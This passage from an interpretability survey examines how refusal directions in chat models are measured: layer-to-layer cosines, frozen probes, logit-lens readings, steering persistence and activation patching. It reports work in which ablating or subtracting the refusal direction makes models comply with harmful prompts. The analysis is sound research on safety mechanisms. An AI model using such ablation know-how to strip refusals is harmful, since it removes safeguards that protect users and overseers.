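where $\Delta_j$ is what layer $j$ writes on average for refused prompts minus what it writes for answered ones. If the layers in between write the same thing for both classes, the cosine stays at exactly 1. If they add a new difference that is as long as the old one and at right angles to it, the cosine falls to 0.71, even though the old difference is all still there.

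Interpreting a cosine between two layers requires a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is the chance cosine, as for the logit lens. It is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, because the squared coordinates of a random unit vector average $1/d$. In 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.022. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), random vectors at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had cosines below 0.05 in absolute value with every direction studied. A cosine of 0.2 between two layers is nine times the chance value in 2,048 dimensions, but the directions are still 78° apart. Shuffled labels give a stricter floor here too.

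The ceiling on the cosine between layers is below 1 because a direction estimated from a limited number of prompts contains noise. To measure this ceiling, one splits the prompts in half, fits a direction to each half at the same layer and takes the cosine between the two directions. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found values between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven base models, but only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. Joad and colleagues estimated refusal directions at layer 20 from 100 small random samples of prompts and found an average cosine of 0.96 with a fixed reference direction.

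The ceiling can also vary between layers of the same model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* resampled the prompts used to compute its refusal directions and got cosines above 0.9 nearly everywhere, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. Running prompts in batches can also change the direction. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* compared directions computed from the same prompts run one at a time and in batches, and found a cosine of about 0.8 at layers 9 and 10 and above 0.99 at layers 16 to 22.

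If the split-half cosines at two layers are $\rho_l$ and $\rho_m$, and the true directions at those layers are the same, the measured cosine between the two estimates should be about $\sqrt{\rho_l \rho_m}$. If both split-half cosines are 0.76, for example, a measured cosine of 0.76 between the layers is no evidence of rotation. This holds only if the noise at the two layers is independent. Estimates from the same prompts share noise, because the residual stream carries much of it from layer $l$ to layer $m$, so their measured cosine is too high. Fitting one layer on half of the prompts and the other layer on the other half avoids this.

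Comparing only neighbouring layers can miss a large rotation. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so five such steps in the same plane add up to about a right angle. If each step instead turns towards a new dimension, the total cosine is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. The full heatmap distinguishes these cases.

Henry measured rotation in 29 base models for 17 concepts, such as deception and urgency, but not for refusal. For each concept, Henry divided the network into segments around the layers where the two classes were furthest apart. The absolute cosine between the directions at the start and end of a segment averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept. Henry points out weaknesses in this measure. The ceiling of about 0.97 comes from the layers with the best separation, and directions at the start of a segment are probably noisier.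 Short segments leave less room to rotate, so the average depends on how the network is divided. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a complete reversal of the direction would count as no rotation.

Henry also compared the direction at the end of each segment with the direction at the next layer. For 45.2% of segments there was no next layer, so the calculation compared the final layer with itself and returned exactly 1. Leaving those segments out lowered the average from 0.906 to 0.828.

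### Projecting later states on a frozen direction

Instead of fitting a new direction at each layer, one can freeze the direction from layer $l$ and project later states on it. The gap between the classes at layer $m$ is then

$$G(l \to m) = \hat{r}^{(l)} \cdot \big(\mu_{\text{refused}}^{(m)} - \mu_{\text{answered}}^{(m)}\big) = \lVert r^{(m)} \rVert \; c(l, m).$$

The gap is the cosine multiplied by the distance between the class averages, so it can grow even while the direction rotates away. If the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5 while the distance rises from 10 to 40, the gap doubles from 10 to 20. A better measure is Cohen's $d$, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the projections within a class, compared with its value for the direction fitted at layer $m$.

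A frozen probe is a similar test. The researcher fits a probe at layer $l$, keeps its weights and offset, and counts how often it classifies new prompts correctly from their states at layer $m$:

$$A(l \to m) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(w^{(l)} \cdot x^{(m)} + b^{(l)}) = y\big],$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for refused prompts and $-1$ for answered ones. If the probe was fitted to standardised activations, the means and standard deviations from layer $l$ have to stay frozen too.

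The more common practice is to fit a new probe at every layer, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) did when it introduced the method. The resulting curve measures how separable the classes are at each layer, but not whether the direction stays the same. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) gives an example from refusal. Three ways of wording a prompt were already separable at layer 1, but a direction fitted anew at each layer did not predict refusals with an AUC above 0.95 until layer 31. The AUC reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. (The AUC is the probability that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one, so 0.5 is chance.) Despite these high scores, the directions at layers 31 and 50 could be quite different.

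A refitted probe is still useful as an upper reference for a frozen probe's performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes this comparison between models instead of layers by applying a base model's probe unchanged to a successor and then training a new probe on the successor. The paper also notes that a probe's score depends only on the state's component along $w$, so movement perpendicular to $w$ does not change the score.

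Frozen probes can therefore remain accurate after a large rotation. Suppose the class averages are six standard deviations apart and the spread is the same in all directions. With a good threshold, a frozen direction with cosine $c$ to the new one classifies a share $\Phi(3c)$ of prompts correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 93% at $c = 0.5$, a rotation of 60°, and 82% at $c = 0.3$.

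A large mean shared by all states causes a different problem. Suppose refused prompts score 3 and answered prompts −3 at layer $l$, and later layers add 20 to every state along the probe direction. The scores are now 23 and 17. The gap is still 6, but the probe labels every prompt as refused. On a test set with 80% refused prompts, its accuracy is 80% and it catches every refusal, which can be mistaken for stability. On a balanced set, its accuracy is 50%, which can be mistaken for a lost signal. Subtracting each layer's mean before applying the probe solves this, as does reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

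Shifts like this occur in real models, which is why the tuned lens includes a constant for each layer. A few coordinates can also change far more than the rest. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance of the states. They also tested frozen readouts by applying the tuned lens trained for one layer to the states of another. Predictions got only slightly worse at nearby layers. They worsened more when the lens was trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions and tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case, so frozen readouts are worth testing both ways between a pair of layers.

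### Overlap of top lens tokens

One can also apply the logit lens to the directions from both layers and compare the words. If $T_l$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens at layer $l$, the overlap is

$$J(l, m) = \frac{|T_l \cap T_m|}{|T_l \cup T_m|}.$$

Two lists of ten tokens that share six contain 14 distinct tokens, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Some tokens score highly for many directions, so unrelated directions overlap more than lists drawn at random from a vocabulary of 152,000, which would almost never share a token. Directions fitted to shuffled labels therefore give a better baseline than random lists, and directions fitted to split halves of the data at one layer show the highest overlap to expect.

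The overlap can be misleading when the top tokens include variants of the same word. Kazei found that the top ten tokens for one probe direction were all forms of "as", so a complete overlap with them would mean agreement on only one word. The token at rank 11 was "there", which also begins refusals in Qwen3-1.7B. Merging variants before counting would bring such words into the comparison.

Directions with similar top tokens can still be far apart. Kazei also examined a sparse autoencoder feature, one of a large set of directions learned separately from general text. Its top tokens were also forms of "as", some of them in Chinese, but it lay 81° from the probe direction.

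A low overlap between the lens tokens at two layers does not imply that the direction's content has changed, since the lens may fail at the earlier layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B the logit lens never gave the right answer at layers 0 to 15 for any tested concept, and began to work between layers 18 and 24. A nonlinear probe was already more than 90% accurate at layer 5 for one group of concepts. We would therefore learn little about the direction by comparing lens tokens from layers 10 and 22 of that model.

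### Nudging the state and reading the change

The measures so far only observe the model. Persistence under intervention involves changing its state. The experimenter adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction at layer $l$, lets the model continue, and compares the state $k$ layers later with the one from an ordinary run on the same prompt:

$$P(l, k) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\hat{r} \cdot \big(x_{\text{nudged}}^{(l+k)} - x^{(l+k)}\big)\Big].$$

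A value of 1 means that later layers have left the nudge unchanged along this direction, 0 means they have cancelled it, and more than 1 means they have amplified it.

Measured persistence depends heavily on the size of the nudge. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) expresses the final state as the sum of the original state at layer $l$, the added vector, and the output of all later layers. Each layer normalises its input, so the later layers' output stays within fixed limits however large the nudge is. Suppose that output can change by at most 20 along the direction. Later layers could then cancel a nudge of 10 completely, but a nudge of 1,000 would always give a persistence between 0.98 and 1.02. A large enough nudge will therefore persist along any direction in any model that normalises its layer inputs this way.

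A natural size for the nudge is the distance between the class averages at layer $l$, or a fraction of it, but effective steering vectors can be much longer. In two language tasks, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change between the model's own states.

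*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that small and large shifts had different effects in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. The experiment shifted an internal variable for the current step at layer 6 and read it with probes at later layers. By the final layers, the readings were almost the same as in ordinary runs, except when the shift aimed at an extreme value.

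Measuring persistence also requires a control with random directions of the same length, because the residual stream passes everything on by default and random directions may also score near 1. A value near 1 also doesn't show that the nudge affects the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of a random nudge falls in dimensions where small changes leave the output unaffected. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures the output's sensitivity by nudging the state by 1% of its length in ten random directions and averaging the change in the logits per unit of nudge. If random nudges also change the output a lot, an effect from the refusal direction is less remarkable.

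The effect of an added vector may also persist in a changed form. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning when added at a single layer, then tracked the resulting change through Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer later, the changes at different tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average. This similarity fell with depth but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the end. However, the changes were nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those later layers. Measuring the change along only one chosen direction could miss most of the effect, so it helps to also record the change's total length and its consistency across prompts.

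### Why stability is weak evidence

Most of these measures would give a direction a high score even if the model never used it. For example, a difference in topic between refused and answered prompts stays in the residual stream until some layer erases it.

The made-up cases below show how the measures can give different results. At layer $l$, refused prompts average 3 along the direction and answered prompts average −3, with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of the test prompts are refused.

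| What later layers do | Cosine | Gap | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write nothing | 1 | 6 | over 99% | over 99% | 1 |
| Erase the component, then write it again from other information | 1 | 6 | over 99% | over 99% | 0 |
| Add 10 to every state along the direction | 1 | 6 | 80% | over 99% | 1 |
| Move the component to a direction at right angles | 0 | 0 | 50% | over 99% | 0 |

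Only the persistence test detects when a component has been replaced. If it has, removing it at layer $l$ would achieve nothing. This is a realistic possibility, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews work on self-repair in which backup attention heads took over after researchers disabled the usual ones.

Low stability is also weak evidence, because a model can move information to a new direction without losing any of it, provided that later layers read it there. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, for example, reports that directions fitted at layers 9 to 15 each separated harmful from harmless prompts by 6.05 to 6.84 standard deviations, yet the cosine between them dropped quickly as the layers got further apart.

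Equally accurate directions can also differ in causal effect, as Marks and Tegmark found for truth directions. Kazei found the same at a single depth of Qwen3-1.7B, using one probe for the final normalised state and another for the same state before normalisation. Pushing along the second probe's direction had half the effect of pushing along the first's.

Henry tested whether a direction is a better target for intervention once it has settled. In 69.2% of combinations, removing the direction just after it had settled reduced the final separation between classes more than removing it at the layer of greatest separation. But the settled layers were also later, which left the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with other layers at matching depth, they gave a larger reduction only 53.3% of the time, no better than chance. Henry measured the separation of internal states,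 so the result does not show how removing a settled direction would affect refusals.

### Two layer-by-layer studies of refusal

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) studied how Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model, refuses politically sensitive questions, mainly about China. They gave each prompt a refusal score between −1 and 1, based on a judge model's labels for several answers. At every layer, they fitted a direction, projected the last-token states of validation prompts onto it, and computed the correlation between the projections and the scores. The correlation was highest in the deeper layers, peaking at 0.835 at layer 42. They also plotted a heatmap of correlations across all layers, but they base their argument on the layer-by-layer curve.

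The correlations support the claim that refusal is easiest to read in the upper layers, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that refusal operates mainly there. Because García-Ferrero and colleagues fitted a new direction at each layer, the correlations don't show whether one direction persists across layers, and a strong signal at layer 42 could result from a decision made in a much earlier layer.

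They also report that the ten largest coordinates of the vector at layer 42 hold only 1.9% of its total magnitude, which shows that the direction isn't aligned with a few coordinates. They argue from this that refusal is spread over many dimensions instead of lying along a single direction, but the result doesn't show how many directions carry refusal, because a single direction can have many non-zero coordinates. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the ten largest coordinates of a random vector also hold about 1.9% of the sum of absolute values.

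A small independent replication of Arditi and colleagues' work, which includes the Qwen-1.8B and Llama-3.2-1B experiments above, compared stability with the effect of interventions. It covered only models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and tested each intervention on 100 harmful prompts, with a language model scoring the answers. In Qwen-1.8B, the refusal directions became similar from about layer 14 onwards, and removing the direction from layer 15 had the largest effect, so stability would have been a good guide to choosing a direction in that model.

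In Llama-3.1-8B, agreement between layers would have been a poor guide to which direction had the strongest causal effect. The directions agreed most with each other in the middle and late layers, but the most effective ones came from around layers 8 to 11. The experimenter suggests that the model decides to refuse early and then carries the direction forward. The heatmap fits that explanation, but it would also fit if later layers wrote a similar direction afresh. The replication also took a direction from one layer and removed it at all layers, so the result shows where the most effective direction was fitted and does not establish that the model makes its decision at layers 8 to 11.

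## Why a clear projection does not show that a direction causes refusal

The logit lens supports one causal conclusion about a direction. It shows how much a state's component along the direction shifts the logits, provided that the component reaches the end of the network unchanged. This condition is easy to forget when the top-ranked tokens are "Sorry" and "cannot".

### What the lens establishes

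Suppose the final state $x_L$ contains a component of size $a$ along the unit direction $\hat{v}$. The unembedding is linear, so each logit is the sum of what this component contributes and what the rest of the state contributes. For token $t$, the component contributes

$$\frac{a}{\lVert x_L \rVert} \, z_t(\hat{v}),$$

where $z_t(\hat{v})$ is the token's lens score for the direction. This is the component's direct effect. For example, if the component is 5, the final state has length 100 and the lens scores "I" 12 points above "Sure", the component adds 0.6 to the gap between their logits. Removing it would change the gap by slightly more or less than 0.6, because the final state would also get shorter and the normalisation would scale up whatever remained.

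Later layers may erase the component before it reaches the final state, in which case its direct effect is zero regardless of what the lens shows. Later layers may also compensate when an experimenter removes the component.

The effect may also be too small to matter. If "I" leads "Sure" by 4 points, reducing that lead by 0.6 still leaves "I" well ahead, so greedy decoding picks the same token. The lens doesn't show this, because its scores don't depend on a vector's length.

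Even a large direct effect does not show where in the model the refusal originates. A middle layer might detect that a request is harmful, and a late layer might then write a vector that raises the logit of "I". The lens would show the late vector clearly but could miss the middle layer's contribution. The late vector may also represent something broader than refusal. Kazei broke down a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B into sparse autoencoder features and found features for apology and hedging as well as refusal openers. Kazei's results on first tokens also showed that a refusal opener does not guarantee a refusal.

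### A network with three coordinates

A made-up network, small enough to work out by hand, shows how far a direction's lens reading can be from its causal role. Each state has three coordinates, and there is no normalisation. The score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" is $h_1 + h_3$, so the model refuses when this is positive. One layer remains after the state we are examining, and it adds the vector $(3h_2, 0, -h_3)$. In other words, it adds three times the second coordinate to the first and erases the third. The final score is therefore

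$$(h_1 + 3h_2) + (h_3 - h_3) = h_1 + 3h_2.$$

A harmful prompt produces the state (−1, 1, 2) and a harmless one produces (−1, 0, 0). The table compares each state's lens score, which ignores the remaining layer, with the final score.

| State before the last layer | Lens score | Final score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: (−1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | "Sorry" |
| Harmless: (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | "Sure" |
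| Harmful without axis 3: (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 2 | "Sorry" |
| Harmful without axis 2: (−1, 0, 2) | 1 | −1 | "Sure" |
| Harmful minus the difference in means: (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | "Sure" |
| Harmless plus the difference in means: (−1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | "Sorry" |

The lens predicts the right answer on the two ordinary prompts, but the wrong one after either axis 2 or axis 3 is removed. Removing axis 3, which the lens decodes as "Sorry", leaves the final score unchanged at 2. Removing axis 2, which has a lens score of zero, turns the refusal into compliance.

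The difference in means between the two states is (0, 1, 2). Removing it stops the refusal and adding it causes one, so it passes both usual causal tests. The lens also reads it as "Sorry", with a score of 2. An experimenter with these results would be right that changing the component changes the answer, but wrong to conclude that the direction works by promoting "Sorry". The lens score comes entirely from axis 3, which the last layer erases, so the 3-point change in the final score comes entirely from axis 2, which the lens cannot read. The direction is much closer to axis 3 (27°) than to axis 2 (63°).

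In a real model we don't know the relevant axes in advance, but we do know the unembedding, which allows a finer test. We split the direction into a part that accounts for its lens score and a remainder with a lens score of zero, then add each separately. In the example, the first part is (1, 0, 1), the projection of (0, 1, 2) onto the vector that defines the score, and the remainder is (−1, 1, 1). Adding the first part to the harmless state raises the final score by 1 and adding the remainder raises it by 2, so most of the effect comes from the part with a lens score of zero.

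The Jacobian lens includes the average effect of later layers, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it would read all three axes correctly here. Small changes to the coordinates alter the final score at rates of 1, 3 and 0. Those rates also hold for large changes because the last layer of this network is linear. In a real model, they hold only for small changes and vary between prompts, so we still need to intervene.

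### Decodable information and used information

Researchers who used probes to study grammar in language models faced the same problem years before anyone looked for refusal directions. They could decode parts of speech and sentence structure from a model's states, but it was unclear what they could conclude about the model from this.

A flexible probe can learn a labelling that has little to do with the model's own computation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced control tasks to check for this. A control task gives each word a random label, such as a part of speech, and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than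 small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Random labels work as a control for words because words recur, so a probe can memorise their labels in training and use them on new sentences. Prompts rarely recur, so if each one gets a random label, any probe will score about 50% on new prompts and the control will be useless. For refusal, the random labels need to be assigned to something that does recur, such as the topic of a request or its template.

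A high score on a control task is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, though another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The model's states encode which word they belong to, so even accuracy on random word labels depends partly on information in the states.

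A perfectly selective probe could still decode information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for use by removing the information from BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context, and measuring how well it still predicts words. The removal procedure trains a linear classifier for a property, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats this on what is left until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

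A probe of BERT identified broad parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut the model's word accuracy from 94% to 62%. Another probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not lower word accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase result shows that a model can hold easily decodable information it does not need for its output.

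As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. Removing the 264 directions that broad parts of speech took up lowered word accuracy to 62%, but removing 264 random ones left it at 90%, so the drop to 62% was specific to the property. The largest effect came from removing grammatical dependencies, which took up 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. This lowered accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so nearly all of the damage was due to the number of directions removed.

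Unchanged performance after a removal can also be misleading. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance hardly changed even when the procedure targeted the correct answer, which the models must have been using. The procedure probably removed too little, because it removes few directions per round for a label with few classes, and the states may contain the same information elsewhere. This problem could easily arise with refusal, which has only two classes.

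### Does lens accuracy predict steering?

The logit lens needs no training, so it avoids some of the problems with probes and might be a better guide to which directions have an effect. Two papers from 2026 tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* defines lens accuracy as the share of prompts for which the correct next token has the highest lens score. The main test uses 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. For each family, Billa computed the difference in means between prompts with the first answer and prompts with the second, added it to the second group's activations, and recorded how much the probability of the first answer rose. In five models, the rank correlation between a family's best lens accuracy and its largest rise in probability was 0.86 to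 0.91.

Trained probes were a much worse guide to where steering works. In a separate test on five broader groups of prompts, logistic regression was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the most effective layer for steering. Steering had no effect at early layers, even though the probe could separate the classes there.

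Many families had a lens accuracy near zero and did not respond to steering. These families raise the correlations for lens accuracy without showing that the lens can rank the rest. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models, but only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B. The effects in Gemma-2-2B were also modest; the largest rise was 0.198.

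Lens accuracy and steering effects both increase with depth, which makes the lens look better at choosing a layer than it is. For the five broader groups in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy (excluding the last layer) gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect. But steering at the second-to-last layer also gave at least 99.6% of that effect for three groups, with 92% for the fourth and 79% for the fifth. Controlling for depth lowered the correlation between lens accuracy and effect across layers from 0.78 to 0.51, so some relationship remains.

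Billa explains the results by applying the direct-effect argument to the steering vector, and the exceptions fit this explanation. For odd and even numbers, lens accuracy was a moderate 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. The difference in means did not point towards "odd", which ranked below 13,000th among its tokens. Gender is a less certain exception. Billa argues that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4 and so had little room to rise, but gives the rise as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another. Measuring the change in log-odds, as the refusal metric does, would reduce the effect of the high starting probability.

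Lens accuracy measures how well the lens reads states from ordinary runs. Refusal researchers usually look instead at the score the lens gives to the steering vector itself. That score predicted steering less well than lens accuracy did, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find cases in which the lens revealed an answer but steering failed. The study used function vectors, which get a model to perform a task without examples in the prompt. For naming capital cities, for instance, Nadaf made the vector by subtracting the average state on bare questions from the average state on questions that followed five worked examples. Across 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 and both failed in one. Steering alone succeeded in ten, and the lens alone in only three.

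The most striking case was capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. With the best wording, adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital for 88% of questions. The correct first token was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of them at any layer.

Much of the conflict between the papers comes from their designs.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Prompts with one answer minus prompts with another | Prompts with worked examples minus bare prompts |
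| Strength | The difference in means as it is | The best of at least eight multiples, from 0.5 to 5 |
| Lens success | Correct token ranks first | Correct first token is in the top ten for over 10% of prompts |
| Steering success | Rise in one token's probability | Correct answer within a few generated tokens, over 10% of the time |
| Comparison | Rank correlation | Counts above and below the thresholds |

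Nadaf's main lens readings come from runs without steering, where Llama-3.1-8B answered only 8% of the capital questions correctly. Unsurprisingly, the lens did not find the correct answer in runs where the model did not output it.

Applying the lens to the steered runs is a fairer test, but the correct token was still in its top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts. This is odd because, at the last layer, a correct lens gives the model's own scores for the next token. A steered model that names the right capital 88% of the time but almost never has it in the top ten must usually write something else first, such as a line break. The lens checks only the first token, while the steering score counts the answer anywhere in the first five. Another possibility is an error in reading the last layer. Kazei notes that the last state saved from Qwen3-1.7B is already normalised, and normalising it again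 would distort the scores. Billa found lens accuracy close to zero at the last layer of some models, where it should equal the model's own accuracy. The lens can still detect the effect of some function vectors. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, steering raised the lens's top-ten accuracy for the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%.

The split of ten cases to three also depends on how steering success is measured. Nadaf defines it by average accuracy over eight wordings of each task, but the published counts match the accuracy for the best wording. With the average, the paper's results give nine cases where steering works without the lens and eight where the lens works without steering. Three of those eight come from a task about reversing a sentence's sentiment, where the lens score is a choice between two options, so a 10% threshold is far below chance. Excluding those three leaves a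 split of nine to five, which is still much closer than ten to three.

Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. A simplified tuned lens recovered only one of 14 cases (this part of the paper counts 14 instead of ten). This lens could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates, so it could not undo a rotation. A decoder that can do less gives weaker evidence when it fails, although Nadaf argues that the restriction makes the failure more convincing.

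A small neural network did better, recovering five of the original ten cases after a check with a control task, so the information was there in a form the unembedding could not decode. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but three of them are about the colours of objects, and the test could not have detected knowledge of colours. The task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover them all, and the network scored at least as well on random labels. The network's failures are also poor evidence that a state lacks the answer, because it found no correct tokens for plurals in the two Gemma models, while the lens found 80% and 90%.

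Nadaf's result about the vectors themselves is more solid. Vectors that gave over 90% accuracy on past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations had top-50 lists of mostly meaningless fragments. Averaged over all tasks, 0.3% to 3.5% of the tokens in these lists were correct answers, depending on the model. This makes sense because the same vector has to work for every input, and a vector for naming capitals could not point towards Paris and Tokyo at once. The vector for naming a word's first letter partly fits this explanation, since in Llama-3.1-8B it pointed towards single letters but not the right ones.

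The two sets of results are compatible. The papers' main tests share one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, Nadaf's figures for the 11 tasks other than sentiment give a rank correlation of 0.85 between lens accuracy and steering accuracy, close to the 0.91 that Billa found. Nadaf's figures for the chat version give only 0.49, partly because steering worked almost perfectly on most tasks. Lens accuracy can therefore be a good rough guide across concepts even though it misses some directions that have a strong effect.

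### What the two studies imply for refusal

Refusal resembles Billa's prompt families in its output. A model's refusals share a few openers, so a refusal direction can point toward one of them, whereas a vector for naming capitals has no single answer to point toward because the answer depends on the country. If we add such a refusal direction near the end of the network and measure its effect on the first token, its logit-lens scores should predict that effect quite well.

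Many refusal directions come from the middle layers, which makes them more like Nadaf's function vectors. Those vectors worked best when Nadaf added them early, typically 12 layers before the logit lens could decode any answer, so that later layers could carry out the task. A refusal direction might similarly carry the information that a request is harmful, which later layers then turn into "I cannot". Such a direction could control refusal even if its top tokens looked like noise, so researchers shouldn't discard a candidate just because those tokens are unreadable.

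Billa also includes a demonstration on refusal, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Billa measured how well the direction separated the two groups at each of the 16 layers, and how much subtracting it raised the probability of compliance at eight of them. The two measures correlated at 0.945. At layer 0, where the direction classified 65% of prompts correctly, subtracting it left the answers unchanged. At layer 13, where it classified all of them correctly, subtracting it made the model comply in the examples shown. Subtracting larger multiples of the direction made the text repetitive.

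The demonstration does not test whether the lens predicts the effect of a refusal direction, because it uses separability in place of lens accuracy. Separability is close to what a probe measures, and Billa's own results for factual prompts show that a probe can be accurate at every layer while steering works at only a few. The correlation also rests on eight layers. Four of them are early layers with almost no effect, and both measures rise with depth, so the difference between early and late layers could produce most of the correlation. The examples show that the intervention can change whole answers, but Billa does not report how often this happens across the 40 harmful prompts or compare the results with those from random directions.

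In one respect, the demonstration counts against a simple lens rule. Steering worked from layer 8 onwards, halfway through the network. For factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the lens decoded nothing at the middle layer, and steering there had almost no effect. If the lens can't decode refusal at layer 8 of the Llama model either, then refusal is another case of steering without decodability. An easy test would be to compute Weng and colleagues' refusal evidence score for the direction at every layer and check whether it predicts the effect of adding the direction better than depth alone does.

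## Activation patching: swapping states between refused and answered prompts

Activation patching replaces one activation in a run on one prompt with the matching activation from a run on another, then lets the model finish. If we put a state from a harmless request into a run on a harmful one and the refusal disappears, the refusal depended on something in the state we replaced. Unlike the logit lens, this test includes the effects of all later layers.

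### Running and scoring a patch

The experimenter chooses two prompts that are as alike as possible, except that the model refuses one and answers the other. The procedure is then:

1. Run the harmful prompt and record its refusal score.
2. Run the harmless prompt, record its score and store its activations.
3. Run the harmful prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute from the changed state and record the new score.
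5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next layer, position or component.

The activation can be the whole residual stream at one position, or only the output of an attention head or an MLP.

A raw change in score is hard to compare between prompt pairs, because some pairs start further apart than others. Researchers therefore divide it by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

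*Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses this normalised logit difference, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the harmful run now scores like the harmless one. A negative value means the patch made the refusal stronger.

For example, if the harmful prompt scores 5, the harmless one −3 and the patched run 1, then $\Delta = (1 - 5)/(-3 - 5) = 0.5$. The refusal token is still ahead by one point, so the model still refuses. In this pair the answer flips only when $\Delta$ exceeds 0.625, so it helps to report how many answers flipped as well as the average $\Delta$.

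The measure becomes unreliable when the two ordinary runs score almost the same. If the model nearly refuses the harmless prompt too, with scores of 5 and 4, a one-point shift counts as a complete recovery. Experimenters should therefore keep only pairs on which the model behaves clearly differently. Borderline prompts can also get a different response without any patching. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model with the same settings.

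### Patching in each direction

Putting harmless activations into a harmful run tests whether the refusal depends on the activation we replaced. Putting harmful activations into a harmless run tests whether they are enough to make the model refuse something it would have answered. The results can differ. Imagine a model in which two attention heads detect danger, and we patch one of them:

| The model refuses if | Harmless value into harmful run | Harmful value into harmless run |
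|---|---|---|
| either head detects danger | still refuses | starts to refuse |
| both heads detect danger | stops refusing | still answers |

The head matters in both models, but in each model one patch fails to detect its effect. In real networks, self-repair can also obscure a component's role.

### The prompt pair, the position and the metric

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) patched activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones. Their main example uses "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The two questions differ in one word, so each token has a counterpart at the same position and the form of the sentence can't explain the result. They patched three consecutive layers at a time at every position, measured how strongly the model then predicted "I'm sorry", and noted whether it went on to write a full refusal.

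Patching positions before the word "bomb" had no effect. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so these states are identical in both runs, and patching them is a useful check that the code works. Patching at "bomb" itself had a strong effect from the shallow layers onwards, as expected, because replacing a word's early state is nearly the same as replacing the word.

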